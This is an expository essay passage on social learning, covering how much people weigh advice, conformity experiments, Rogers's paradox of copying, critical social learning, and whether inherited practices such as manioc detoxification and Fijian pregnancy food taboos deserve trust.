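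The ideal weight on advice is lower for someone who has good reason to think she knows more than her adviser. A weight of 0.39 would be right if the adviser's typical error were a quarter larger than her own. Some people are in that position, but the members of a group who advise one another cannot all be.

A shortfall of this size need not do much harm. If two estimates are equally good and independent, averaging them halves the variance of the error, and always moving 39% of the way from one to the other reduces it by 48%. But few people may actually behave like the average. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) repeats a warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick that an average can hide a mixture of strategies. Someone who ignores advice 61% of the time and copies it outright the other 39% also has an average weight of 0.39, but she gains nothing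 unless she can tell which estimate is better. *Neural correlates of Bayesian social belief updating in the medial prefrontal cortex* (2025) suggests that people do a bit of both. Its participants' answers fitted a model in which they combined the evidence sensibly but also tended to stick with their existing answer.

People waste more of the benefit of advice when several people give it. In *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* (2020), participants saw three other people's estimates. To give all four estimates equal weight, participants needed to move three quarters of the way towards the average of the other three. They moved between 28% and 42% of the way, depending on how spread out the estimates were. If the estimates are independent and equally good, moving 35% of the way reduces the variance of the final estimate by about 54%, compared with 75% for equal weights.

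People give better advisers more weight, but not enough. Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. An adviser who is better than the person being advised deserves more than half the weight. These averages are probably a little too high, because studies with low weights seem more likely to have gone unpublished and researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero.

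### People who follow too much

The best-known experiments on conformity seem to show the opposite. In the 1950s the American psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each participant sat with six to eight people working for Asch, who all gave the same wrong answer on certain trials. The 123 participants went along with the wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials, although the right one was easy to see.

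Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Bern with 202 people, mostly students, each in a group with five confederates. Participants answered wrongly 33% of the time when the confederates did, and hardly ever when the confederates answered correctly. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications had found an average of 25%. In both cases, most answers were independent even under unanimous pressure, which popular accounts of Asch tend to leave out.

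Franzen and Mader also asked about politics. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the confederates said they should not. Over five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. This is not directly comparable to the 33% for lines, because every participant heard the group before answering, so the gap is between people pushed towards yes and people pushed towards no.

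The people who conformed in the line task may not have been reasoning badly. In Bern, the real participant heard four people answer before his turn. If each person judges such lines correctly 99 times in 100, and the four were honest and independent, then four against one favours their answer by about a million to one. By that standard, the participants who trusted their own eyes gave too little weight to the others' answers. But a sensible person would start to suspect a trick, or that the later speakers were copying the first one. Participants in Asch's task aren't told how reliable the others are, so the task can't show how much they should have followed them.

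Some participants probably also said things they did not believe. Franzen and Mader paid half of their participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and errors fell from 33% to 25%. They describe an earlier experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, with 90 participants, in which paying for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. We would expect this if people conform on easy questions mainly to avoid standing out, and on hard ones because they think the others may know better. However, other experiments with rewards have had conflicting results, and several were small.

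A more direct test is to let people answer in private. According to Franzen and Mader, groups still influence people whose answers are anonymous, so fear of disapproval cannot be the whole explanation. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out a weakness in the usual comparison, in which one group answers aloud and another answers in private. Those in the private group hear everyone else answer aloud and may wonder why they alone are treated differently.

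March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, found that people followed others too much even when nobody else saw their guesses. Seven players took turns guessing which of two states was true, using private signals that were right two times in three, and everyone saw their guesses. Eight others watched and made guesses that nobody else saw. The watchers' own signals were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time, depending on the part of the experiment, and the watchers knew which rate applied.

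Because the seven public players soon started copying one another, even a long run of identical guesses held no more information than two private signals. Two such signals give odds of 4 to 1, while a signal that is right 86% of the time gives odds of 6 to 1, so watchers with the strong signal should always have trusted it. But when the guesses against it outnumbered the guesses for it by four or more, the average watcher followed the majority. These watchers would have earned more if they had never seen the others' guesses.

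The same people followed others too little when their own signals were weak. With the 57% signal, they went along with a single contrary guess only slightly more often than they stuck to their own signal, although the incentive to go along was 1.75 times as strong as the incentive to stick. The watchers divided almost equally into good learners, conformists and dissenters. The Pittsburgh students also included both people who tended to go their own way and people who tended to follow the group.

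### What reconciles the findings

Differences in the strength of the evidence explain much of the conflict. In the advice experiments, people hear from one or a few others who are about as reliable as themselves, and give their advice too little weight. March and Ziegelmeyer's watchers saw a long row of guesses that were mostly copies, and gave them too much weight. People seem to adjust for the quality of evidence in the right direction but not far enough, which would produce both errors.

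March and Ziegelmeyer ran three further experiments to find out what causes the two mistakes. In the first, watchers saw the public players' signals instead of their guesses. Watchers with strong signals still gave them up too readily, so part of the problem was that they combined even plain evidence badly. In the second, watchers knew that the public guesses came from computers that reasoned perfectly. They followed the guesses even more excessively, because they treated each one as if it revealed a new signal when the computer was often just copying. But watchers with weaker signals now did rather well when only a few guesses contradicted them.

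In the third follow-up, human players made the guesses again, and the watchers again trusted their weak signals too much. They wrongly believed that the public players paid little attention to their own signals, so they thought a guess revealed less than it did. Some of what looks like self-centredness in cascade games is therefore a low opinion of how other people make decisions.

This explanation works less well for advice, where the adviser has only given an estimate. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven computer-generated advisers of varying accuracy and confidence. For every trial, they calculated the best possible use of the advice given what the participant could have known by then, which is a fairer standard than a fixed weight of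 0.5. People relied more on the better advisers, but they still gave their own judgement and confidence too much weight, and they fell furthest short of the best use when the adviser was good. These errors persisted in a second experiment, where the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, so not knowing who is the better judge is not the main cause.

### Which explanations of self-favouring survive

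Morin and colleagues found problems with several familiar explanations for why people favour their own views over other people's. People are not simply slow to change their minds, because in the same kinds of experiment they make good use of new evidence that doesn't come from other people. Self-favouring isn't specifically Western, since researchers have also found it in Japan and China and among pastoralists in the Altiplano. Bailey and colleagues found no link between the weight people give to advice and how individualistic their country is. They also found no effect of age among adults, but self-favouring does seem to develop as children grow up. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword* (2022), ten-year-olds gave another person's estimate about the same weight as their own, while twenty-year-olds gave it a weight of about 0.2.

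In one experiment, researchers showed participants someone else's estimate and told them it was their own earlier answer. The participants favoured it, although they had no reasons for it and had not thought of the number first. This counts against the view, held by many researchers, that people trust their own opinion because they know the reasons for it. It also counts against the explanation that others give, which is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of. The result also makes it unlikely that people favour their own answers only because they worked harder on them.

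Distrust of strangers, who could be lying or careless, is another possible explanation, but in most of these experiments nobody is trying to persuade the participant of anything. Morin and colleagues also cite a cascade-like experiment in which people were more willing to follow advice than to imitate what the adviser did. If people feared manipulation, we would expect them to be more suspicious of the advice.

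Cruz y Celis Peniche (2026), in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information*, tested distrust more directly, with 240 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants learned how much two imaginary crops paid, either by growing them or by watching what other players earned. They then chose repeatedly between the crop they thought better and another with a guaranteed return. If people regarded second-hand information as riskier, those who had learned from others should have chosen the guaranteed return more often, but there was no clear difference. A moderate effect is still possible, and some participants may not have thought of anonymous players' earnings as social information. Cruz y Celis Peniche suggests that people in earlier experiments preferred to explore for themselves because it was more fun. This may well be true of the arrowhead hunts, but it can't explain cascade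 games, where people receive their own draw as passively as they see others' guesses.

No single explanation covers all five kinds of task. The finding that has held up best is that people give extra weight to an answer because they believe it is theirs, though this describes the bias more than it explains it. The preference can also reverse. In the study of Bayesian updating, participants who were unsure of themselves and heard from a confident peer gave the peer's estimate more weight than their own. This is a good habit only if confident people are usually right.

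Some participants may also rely on themselves because doing so can help other people. In an earlier experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer, players whose guesses were public stuck to their own signals more than players whose guesses were private, unless the case for following others was strong, and the gap widened as the session went on. The researchers concluded that the public players had realised that an honest guess would inform those who came after them. Surveys of participants' attitudes give mixed support. One study found that more generous people preferred individual information, and another found no such link. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (2021) uses a mathematical model to propose a more selfish benefit. In the model, people who find things out for themselves are less accurate but gain influence because others need to listen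 to them. Neither motive can explain why people ignore advice in an experiment where nobody will see their answer.

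## Why free copying can leave a group no wiser

People who rely on themselves when they should copy usually do worse, but others may benefit from having someone informed to copy. People who copy save themselves the trouble of finding out, but they give others nothing new to use. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, by the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1988), describes a simple model in which copying takes little effort and the more successful way of learning spreads. Copying becomes more common until it is no better than finding out for oneself, and the group then does only as well as if nobody could copy. Researchers call this Rogers's paradox because most people assume that learning from one another made humans so successful.

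### How copying loses its advantage

Suppose a shoal off a coast has enough fish for every boat that finds it. Each night it has a 10% chance of moving. Some skippers spend $20 on fuel every morning to search for it. They find it half the time and bring in a catch worth $100, so they make an average profit of $30 a day. Other skippers spend nothing on searching and go wherever a randomly chosen boat fished the day before. These numbers come from *Model 18*, a programming tutorial on Rogers's model, with dollars in place of its units of success.

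1. When nearly everyone searches, half of yesterday's boats were on the shoal. A copier finds it if the boat she copies did and the shoal hasn't moved since, which happens 45% of the time. She clears $45, more than the searchers.
2. Copying therefore spreads. In Rogers's version this happens by natural selection, because successful copiers leave more offspring, who also copy.
3. Copiers now often copy other copiers, whose information is older. When the shoal moves, only the searchers can find it again, and there are fewer of them.
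4. Copying earns less and less. Once five boats in six are copying, a copier also clears only $30, and nobody gains by switching.

If a share *q* of the boats copy, the share of all boats on the shoal on an average day is *a* = 0.5(1 − *q*)/(1 − 0.9*q*), and a copier makes a profit of $90 × *a*.

| Boats that copy | Copier clears | Searcher clears | Average for all boats | Boats on the shoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
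| 0% | $45 (the first copier) | $30 | $30 | 50% |
| 55% | $40 | $30 | $36 | 45% |
| 83% | $30 | $30 | $30 | 33% |
| 95% | $16 | $30 | $16 | 17% |
| 100% | $0 | $30 (the first searcher) | $0 | 0% |

A moderate amount of copying helps the fleet. Average earnings peak when about 55% of the boats copy, but a copier still earns $10 more than a searcher at that point, so skippers keep switching to copying until the gain is gone. By then the fleet knows less than it did without copying, since only a third of the boats are on the shoal instead of half. Average earnings are the same as without copying because the savings on fuel make up for the worse information.

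Rogers found the same loss of knowledge in his own example, an imaginary species called the snerdwump. Its world has two possible states, with one suitable behaviour for each. With the values in his graph, copying spreads to 56% of the population, and the share of snerdwumps behaving suitably falls from 100% to 75%. A population of copiers can stay well informed only if the world hardly ever changes. For 90% of snerdwumps to copy while their behaviour still closely matches the world (a correlation of 0.9), the world would have to change only about once every 162 generations, which is nearly 4,700 years for humans.

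Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, reproduced the result with 1,000 simulated agents over 200,000 time steps. The best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. An agent learning for itself succeeded 66% of the time, which a 5% cost reduced to 62.7%. Copying was free, and it worked if the other agent had the right behaviour and the world had not just changed. The probability of surviving each step was 0.93 for agents with the right behaviour and 0.85 for the rest, and new agents inherited a survivor's way of learning. When agents could only learn for themselves, the share of well-adapted agents settled at about 0.58 (0.627 × 0.93). It settled at about the same level when they could also copy. The share falls in the boats example but not here, because Collins and colleagues treat the cost of learning as a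 lower chance of success instead of a separate expense.

The simulation illustrates the outcome better than the mechanism. By the paper's formulas, the first copier would succeed less than 58% of the time, which is worse than learning alone. The formulas therefore don't explain why copying would spread, but Rogers's own equations do.

### Searching as a public good

The fleet loses out because a searcher's discovery helps boats that never pay her for it. In a fleet of 120 boats, 100 end up copying and 20 searching. If one copier starts to search, her own profit stays at $30, but once the effect has spread, the other 99 copiers each earn about 58 cents a day more, or about $58 a day in total.

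Economists call something a public good if people can enjoy it without paying and one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others. Knowledge of where the fish are is a public good, and so is the discovery that a medicine label is wrong, if whoever finds the error announces it. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes economic models in which people who can watch one another try fewer new things than would be best for the group, because each person waits for others to try them. The experimental evidence is mixed, though several studies have found that people explore less in groups.

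### Prices and forecasts

Investors face a similar problem. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz examined the common assumption that a share's price reflects everything anyone knows about the company. If it did, investors could learn all of it from the price and would have no reason to pay for research. But if nobody did research, the price would have no information to reflect. According to *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2020), Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices must stay slightly wrong, by enough for people who do research to recover their costs.

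De Courson and colleagues suspect that the errors are much bigger. They side with the economist Fischer Black, who thought that market prices were typically within a factor of two of the true value. They also suspect, but have not tested, that markets go through cycles. When prices are nearly right, research hardly pays, so investors do less of it. Prices then drift away from the true value until research becomes profitable again.

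Rogers's copiers each follow one other individual. Following a majority can fail too, even though the majority of several independent judgements is usually more reliable than any one of them. De Courson and colleagues describe a forecasting game that shows this, which Curty and Marsili published in 2006. Everyone predicts which of two things will happen. Informed players do some research and are right slightly more than half the time, say 52%. Followers have no information and start with a random guess. Then, one at a time, followers each look at 11 randomly chosen players and adopt the majority's prediction, repeating this until opinions settle.

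When followers are rare, nearly all 11 of those players are informed and independent, and their majority is right about 55% of the time. A few more followers improve the result, because followers are now more accurate than informed players and so are better to sample. Beyond a certain number, followers mostly sample one another. They then settle into a state where most are right or most are wrong, and chance in the early guesses can decide which. Their average accuracy falls as their number grows, and it reaches 50% if nobody is informed.

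Players who care only about accuracy keep becoming followers until following is right only 52% of the time. By then nearly everyone follows and nearly everyone agrees, but the group is no more reliable than one informed player. This differs from an information cascade, in which people ignore their own information, because these followers never had any. The world also stays the same while players decide, so copying can fail even when nobody's information is out of date.

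### What the paradox depends on

In the fishing example, a searcher clears $30 no matter how many other boats search. When skippers no longer gain by switching between searching and copying, copiers must earn the same as searchers, so everyone earns $30. Rogers's argument depends on this step. A group can escape the paradox if learning for oneself becomes more rewarding as fewer people do it, or if people can combine it with copying. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* reports Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's argument that the result isn't a paradox when the only benefit of copying is to spare people the burden of learning for themselves. Boyd and Richerson found that copying can raise average success if it also improves what people learn for themselves.

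Rogers listed four things his model leaves out that might explain why human culture works. In the model, copiers choose whom to copy at random, so successful individuals have no more influence than unsuccessful ones. They do not favour better behaviours over worse ones. Nobody improves on what they have copied, so copied knowledge can only go out of date. And nobody considers how good the available information is when deciding whether to copy.

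The model's result also depends on a changing world. When the tutorial's author sets the chance of change to zero, copiers take over and everyone is better off, because a correct behaviour stays correct. The model also assumes that a behaviour works equally well however many people adopt it, which Rogers thought was reasonable for farming and foraging methods but a poor assumption about social behaviour. The assumption that each individual either always copies or never does is harder to defend, and *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* uses the paradox as an example of what goes wrong when models are too simple. Rogers called the model far too simple to describe human culture realistically. He didn't doubt that culture is useful to people, but he wanted to show that its usefulness needs explaining.

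In a more realistic model, copying can also make a group less successful. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. Each individual could copy only its neighbours, and its offspring settled next to it. Copying often kept spreading even after it had pushed average success below what the group would have achieved without it. Copiers next to an individual learner got fresh information without having to gather it themselves, so they did better than the learner and kept spreading outwards. Copiers deeper inside a cluster of copiers could copy only one another and did badly. When individuals' survival depended on their success, copying could spread until the whole population died out.

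Copying did raise average success in one case, when learning for oneself carried a large penalty and the world had only ten possible states. This happened because successful parents passed on their behaviour before their offspring moved away, and neighbours could copy it.

### Copying first and checking if it fails

*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes the best-known solution to this problem. A "critical social learner" copies first, and learns for herself only if what she copied proves unsatisfactory.

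On the coast, a critical skipper goes where another boat fished yesterday and searches only if she finds no fish there. When the shoal moves, no copied location has fish, so the whole fleet searches and half the boats find the shoal that day. If it then stays put, three quarters of the boats are on it the next day. On an average day, about 91% of the boats are on the shoal and each skipper clears about $87, compared with $30 in a fleet that only searches or in Rogers's mixture of searchers and copiers. Critical skippers also do better the more of them there are, because the boats they copy are more likely to have found the shoal. Each skipper searches when it is in her own interest, so nobody has to search for the public's benefit.

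Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats pure copying and usually beats learning alone. Once it is common, other strategies in their model can displace it only if copying is very inaccurate or much more burdensome than learning alone, or if the world changes very quickly. The success rate of individual learning makes little difference.

The strategy also requires people to notice a failure while there is still time to try something else. An empty net is obvious by mid-morning, but some failures show up much later. De Courson and colleagues point out that people can judge a way of building canoes by the canoes it produces, but cannot tell which of two forecasts is better until the event happens, when it is too late to change their minds. A critical learner would therefore do badly at the forecasting game.

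Copying first is also a poor choice if other people's circumstances often differ from one's own. In one set of simulations, Rendell and colleagues gave neighbours the same conditions only about 44% of the time. Individuals who copied first often failed and then also incurred the penalty for learning on their own. Those who learned on their own first, and copied only if that failed, did better unless the penalty was large. In some other conditions, pure copying still beat both strategies and the paradox remained.

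Collins and colleagues modeled what happens when people can also copy an AI system that has learned from them. Copying it is free, yet the share of well-adapted people still settles at about 0.58, because the system is only as likely to be right as the average person at each step and adds no knowledge that people lacked. Making the system unavailable whenever it is likely to do worse than a person's own learning greatly reduces its use but leaves that share unchanged. The share does rise if people are critical learners, who try the system's answer and then learn for themselves when it fails, though this helps less in a fast-changing world. It can also rise substantially if the system learns about the world directly, successfully and with little effort. If the system often learns the wrong thing, the group suffers unless people check its answers. In another version, each use of the system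 makes a person 10% worse at learning alone, and the group does worse than critical learners who suffer no such loss. When these people can also copy one another, which takes more effort, they use the system less and the group does well again. The model has a single right answer and a very simple AI system, and Collins and colleagues warn against using it as more than a prompt for further thinking.

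### Copying people who already use their best option

Another way out is to drop the assumption that the behaviour people copy is a random sample of what others know. In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Luke Rendell and colleagues reported a computer tournament in which people submitted strategies for when to copy and when to try things out alone. According to *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, the most successful strategies relied almost exclusively on copying, even though the environment kept changing. Most theories had predicted that a mixture of copying and learning alone would win.

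They did well because the individuals they copied were usually using the best behaviour they knew. Suppose fishing spots yield anything from $0 to $100 a day, with every amount equally likely. A skipper who picks a spot at random can expect $50. Another skipper has tried four spots and now fishes at the best of them, which yields $80 on average. Anyone who copies her benefits from all four trials without making any or even knowing that she made them. But if the yields changed every day, yesterday's best spot would be no better than any other.

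The tournament is weaker evidence that copying is good for groups. A strategy won by doing better than its competitors, which Rogers's copiers also do while they are spreading. Copiers also depend on somebody having tried the four spots.

Copiers can choose even better when they can see how well others are doing. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* examined contests where entrants could see and reuse one another's code. Every entry after the first contained at least one line from an earlier entry, and only 3.8% were at least half new. By the study's measure, half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the current leader. Far fewer were that similar to entries submitted after the leader, so people were deliberately copying the best. The contests had a public score that showed at once which code was best, but people choosing a doctor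 or a pension fund have no such score and may end up copying whoever is most popular.

### Rewarding original voices

Forecasters often have to choose whom to copy before anyone knows who is right. De Courson and colleagues found that following people with good records can backfire. In their version of the forecasting game, 98% of the players are followers, and each keeps a list of people to listen to. From time to time, a follower drops the person with the worst recent record and picks a replacement, usually someone who already has a large audience. Informed players have slightly better records on average, but their records vary more, because they make their mistakes alone while followers all make the same ones. The person with the worst record is therefore often an informed player on a run of bad luck. As a result, informed players lose their audience, and followers end up right only about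 half the time.

Followers do better if they also give people credit for disagreeing with the others on their list. An informed player's prediction doesn't depend on the crowd's, so originality is a sign that someone may have looked for herself. But followers can value originality too much. If they listen only to informed players, they miss the predictions of other followers, who have combined several opinions and are more accurate.

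This doesn't explain why anybody would stay informed, since informed players have to do their own research and are less accurate than followers. De Courson and colleagues therefore assume that people also gain from having an audience, for example through prestige, a university post or consulting fees. The fewer informed players there are, the more followers seek each of them out, so the reward for being informed grows. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* presents the later published version of this model.

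The arrangement works only if the reward for having an audience is moderate. Three types of player can then coexist. Informed players do the research, followers who like originality listen to them, and the remaining followers pick up the information second-hand. If the reward is too small, informed players die out. If it is too large, the followers who like originality die out because they lose listeners by making unusual predictions. The informed players then lose their audience and die out too. In both cases, the survivors do no better than chance.

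Impostors are a more serious problem. They can look original without doing any research by finding out what most people think and predicting the opposite. When de Courson and colleagues allowed this on questions that informed players got right only 52% of the time, impostors spread and the benefit disappeared. On easier questions, impostors made too many mistakes to keep an audience and the arrangement survived, so it should work better for weather forecasting than for finance. Even where it works, the crowd sometimes settles on the wrong answer.

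There is some evidence that people value independent thinkers. De Courson and colleagues cite studies in which people rated those with unusual opinions as more courageous or likeable, or gave more weight to advice from people who had formed their opinions independently. As far as they knew, though, nobody had directly tested whether people prefer to listen to someone because she often disagrees with the majority.

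## When inherited practices deserve trust though nobody can explain them

Copying first and checking only after a failure works well for fishing skippers, because they soon notice an empty net. With many inherited practices, failure is harder to notice. A cook who throws out the water from her kidney beans could stop doing so and notice no difference for years. Her best evidence for the practice may be that it has lasted. The strength of that evidence depends on what makes practices last.

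### How a practice can improve without a designer

A practice can improve over generations without anyone knowing which detail made the difference, if people carry it out in slightly different ways and learners tend to copy whoever does best. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that selective copying of successful solutions was enough to produce such improvement in laboratory experiments.

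Suppose the cooks in a village prepare the same root in slightly different ways, some healthier than others. Each girl watches five cooks and copies the one whose family looks healthiest. If health follows a bell curve, the healthiest of five families is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. But health also depends on luck and money, so the chosen cook's method is only 1.16*r* standard deviations better than average, where *r* is the correlation between how good a method is and how healthy the family looks. If the quality of methods has a standard deviation of *s*, and careless copying lowers it by *d*, each generation changes the average quality by

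1.16*rs* − *d*

Selective copying adds more than half a standard deviation per generation when *r* is 0.5, but less than 0.06 of a standard deviation when *r* is 0.05, and small copying mistakes can cancel that smaller gain. If every cook uses the same method, *s* is zero and the girls have nothing to choose between.

People learning to cook seldom survey five cooks. Henrich and Henrich (2010) suggest in *The evolution of cultural adaptations* that children first learn what they can from their families, which takes little effort, and later copy more successful or respected people who do something different. In theory, even if only a small share of learners do this, it can keep copying errors from eroding a good practice.

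### Three experiments with a wheel

In Lille, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it. The device was a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. Students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries to make the wheel faster, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, which cut the descent from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible wheel would have taken about 23 seconds.

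After their five tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would win. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average, and the fifth students got 4.5. In 14 more chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. A wheel rolls faster if its weights are close to the hub, and it starts better if its centre of mass is high and to the right. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both principles. Those who inherited a theory about one principle understood that principle better and the other worse, probably because they mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory.

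François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected the test was flawed. Each question offered the answer "no difference", which was never right, and students who assumed all three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by one of the Lyon researchers, describes how they rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. In their results, published in 2021, understanding rose along with speed. They concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to think about how physical objects behave, is important for improving technology over generations.

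A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, ran the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg and reported the results in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). The wheels got faster again. Test scores rose only slightly and had no clear relation to speed, even without the "no difference" option. But the participants' written theories, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues think the test was a poor measure because it asked participants to compare wheels, when they had practised building them.

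So the Lille students probably understood more than their scores suggested, although most of their theories were wrong or incomplete. After every try, participants in all three cities learned how fast the wheel had gone. The experiments are good evidence that people can improve something they only partly understand if they can see how well it works. They are much weaker evidence about a food whose ill effects take twenty years to appear.

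### What Hadza bow makers know

The Hadza of northern Tanzania make the powerful bows they hunt with, and boys start making their own at about three. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study in which Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood compared what 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, believed about bows with what engineers know. The men predicted how small changes would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One question was whether the arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the bow.

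The bow makers understood only some of the trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Older men did not know more than younger ones, and nobody stood out as an expert on how bows work. Harris thinks both sides of the debate are partly right, since some features of the bow probably depend on understanding.

An interview can miss what a person knows how to do but can't explain, and the Lyon team's idea of technical reasoning includes reasoning without words. Still, a bow maker who answers the questions wrongly can make a bow that kills game, and if he makes a bad one, he finds out on the next hunt.

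### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root whose bitter varieties can release dangerous amounts of cyanide. The Tukanoans of the north-west Amazon prefer to grow these varieties, partly because they yield more, according to *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day making the roots safe.

Joseph Henrich made this the best-known argument for trusting tradition in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In a passage quoted in *Cassavas* (2022), a MetaFilter forum discussion, he imagines a self-reliant Tukanoan mother who decides to drop the steps that seem unnecessary. She would reason roughly like this:

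1. Untreated roots taste bitter and soon make people ill, so the point of the work must be to remove the bitterness.
2. After the early steps and boiling, the bitterness has gone and nobody falls ill.
3. The remaining steps therefore look like a waste of time, and she drops them.
4. Her family seems well for years, which appears to confirm that she was right.

The small amount of cyanide left in the food may be causing goitre or nerve damage. By the time symptoms appear, she has little reason to connect them with a change she made long ago. She would not have seen these conditions in her neighbours, because their methods prevent them.

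In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin doubt that the last step takes any faith. The women only have to let the boiled mixture stand for a few days. Mercier and Morin asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the original research, whether this affects the taste. She replied that it makes the bread sourer and improves its texture, and that people often comment on how well a woman's bread turns out. A mother who skipped the wait would hear complaints about her bread at the next meal. Mercier and Morin admit that Tukanoans may like the sour taste only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing whether people from other cultures prefer it too.

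If they are right, cooks got quick feedback on flavour but not on cyanide. Taste then protects people only as long as bread that tastes right is also safe. A cook who found a quicker way to make the bread sour could keep the flavour but leave in dangerous amounts of cyanide.

### What happened when people did take shortcuts

In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling studied a case in which people shortened an inherited practice. Women in the Bandundu region had always soaked bitter cassava roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway reached the capital, Kinshasa, and traders asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because softer ones broke up on the lorries. When prices were good, the women cut the soaking further, often to a single night. Konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses both legs, became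 common in the region. In neighbouring Bas-Zaire, all 20 women interviewed soaked their roots for at least four nights, and the researchers found no reports of konzo outbreaks.

The researchers had two local women prepare roots using three shortcuts, then measured the cyanide left in the flour. The safe level is about 10 milligrams per kilogram.

| Preparation | Soaking | Cyanide left (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
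| Whole roots dried for four days | One night | 115 |
| Roots pounded wet and dried for a day | One night | 26 |
| Roots pounded wet and dried for a day | Two nights | 185 |

With the pounded roots, a second night of soaking left seven times as much poison. Pounding lets the poisonous compounds break down, but only while the pulp is damp, and the roots soaked for a second night were softer and dried too quickly. Anyone who assumed that a little more soaking would be a little safer would have been wrong. People who followed the old method of soaking for several nights avoided the problem without having to know about it.

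The women shortened the soaking because they were very poor and needed the money, not because they had reasoned that the tradition was unnecessary. They knew that briefly soaked roots could cause dizziness and vomiting within hours. People in Bas-Zaire had less need to take that risk, and their staple dish required soft, well-soaked roots, so shortening the soaking would have ruined it. Banea and colleagues suggested that the health advice for Bandundu might be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods." They based this suggestion on interviews and chemical tests rather than a general respect for tradition.

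### Fijian food taboos

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, reef fish are the main source of protein, and some carry ciguatera, a toxin that can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a sample of 60 adults, 58% remembered at least one bout of fish poisoning. Henrich and Henrich asked local women which foods were taboo in pregnancy. More than 87% named each of the five toxic kinds on the checklist: moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle. Hardly anyone named staples such as yams and cassava.

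To see whether the taboos worked, the researchers collected the histories of 75 women and 269 pregnancies. The women recalled 0.070 fish poisonings a year in ordinary adult life, 0.043 during pregnancy (39% lower) and 0.027 while breastfeeding (61% lower). The paper's headline figure for pregnancy is a 30% drop, which matches the rate for the last 28 weeks. Leaving out the early weeks is sensible, because morning sickness puts many women off all fish.

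The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. A rate of 0.043 a year over 269 pregnancies comes to only about nine poisonings, all reported from memory. Almost every woman kept the taboos, so the researchers could not compare those who did with those who didn't.

A woman who tried to check the taboos would learn almost nothing. Most fish of the forbidden kinds carry too little poison to cause symptoms, and people eat them regularly at other times. If the figures are right, ignoring the taboos would cause one extra poisoning in every 50 or 60 pregnancies. The women averaged between three and four pregnancies each, so more than nine in ten could have ignored the taboos all their lives without an extra poisoning. They would have enjoyed more moray eel and turtle, which islanders prize, and told their daughters that the taboos were pointless.

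If the harm is too rare for a woman to notice, it is also too rare to make the women who keep the taboos look much healthier, so *r* must be tiny, which is a problem for the theory. Henrich and Henrich found that women learned the taboos from their families and from respected older women. This is a better explanation of how the taboos spread than of how they came to cover the right fish. Islanders may have known which fish were dangerous and been more careful in pregnancy. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* reports that Fijians in other provinces know which species are toxic and, for some species, the reefs and seasons in which they are most dangerous.

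Between 13% and 37% of the women also reported taboos on foods such as octopus, freshwater eel and spices. Henrich and Henrich think some of these taboos give no protection and are by-products of how people think about food. A girl learning the rules could not easily tell these taboos from the useful ones.

### Chesterton's fence

The English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to find out what it is for before asking permission to remove it.

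1. People do not put up fences without a reason.
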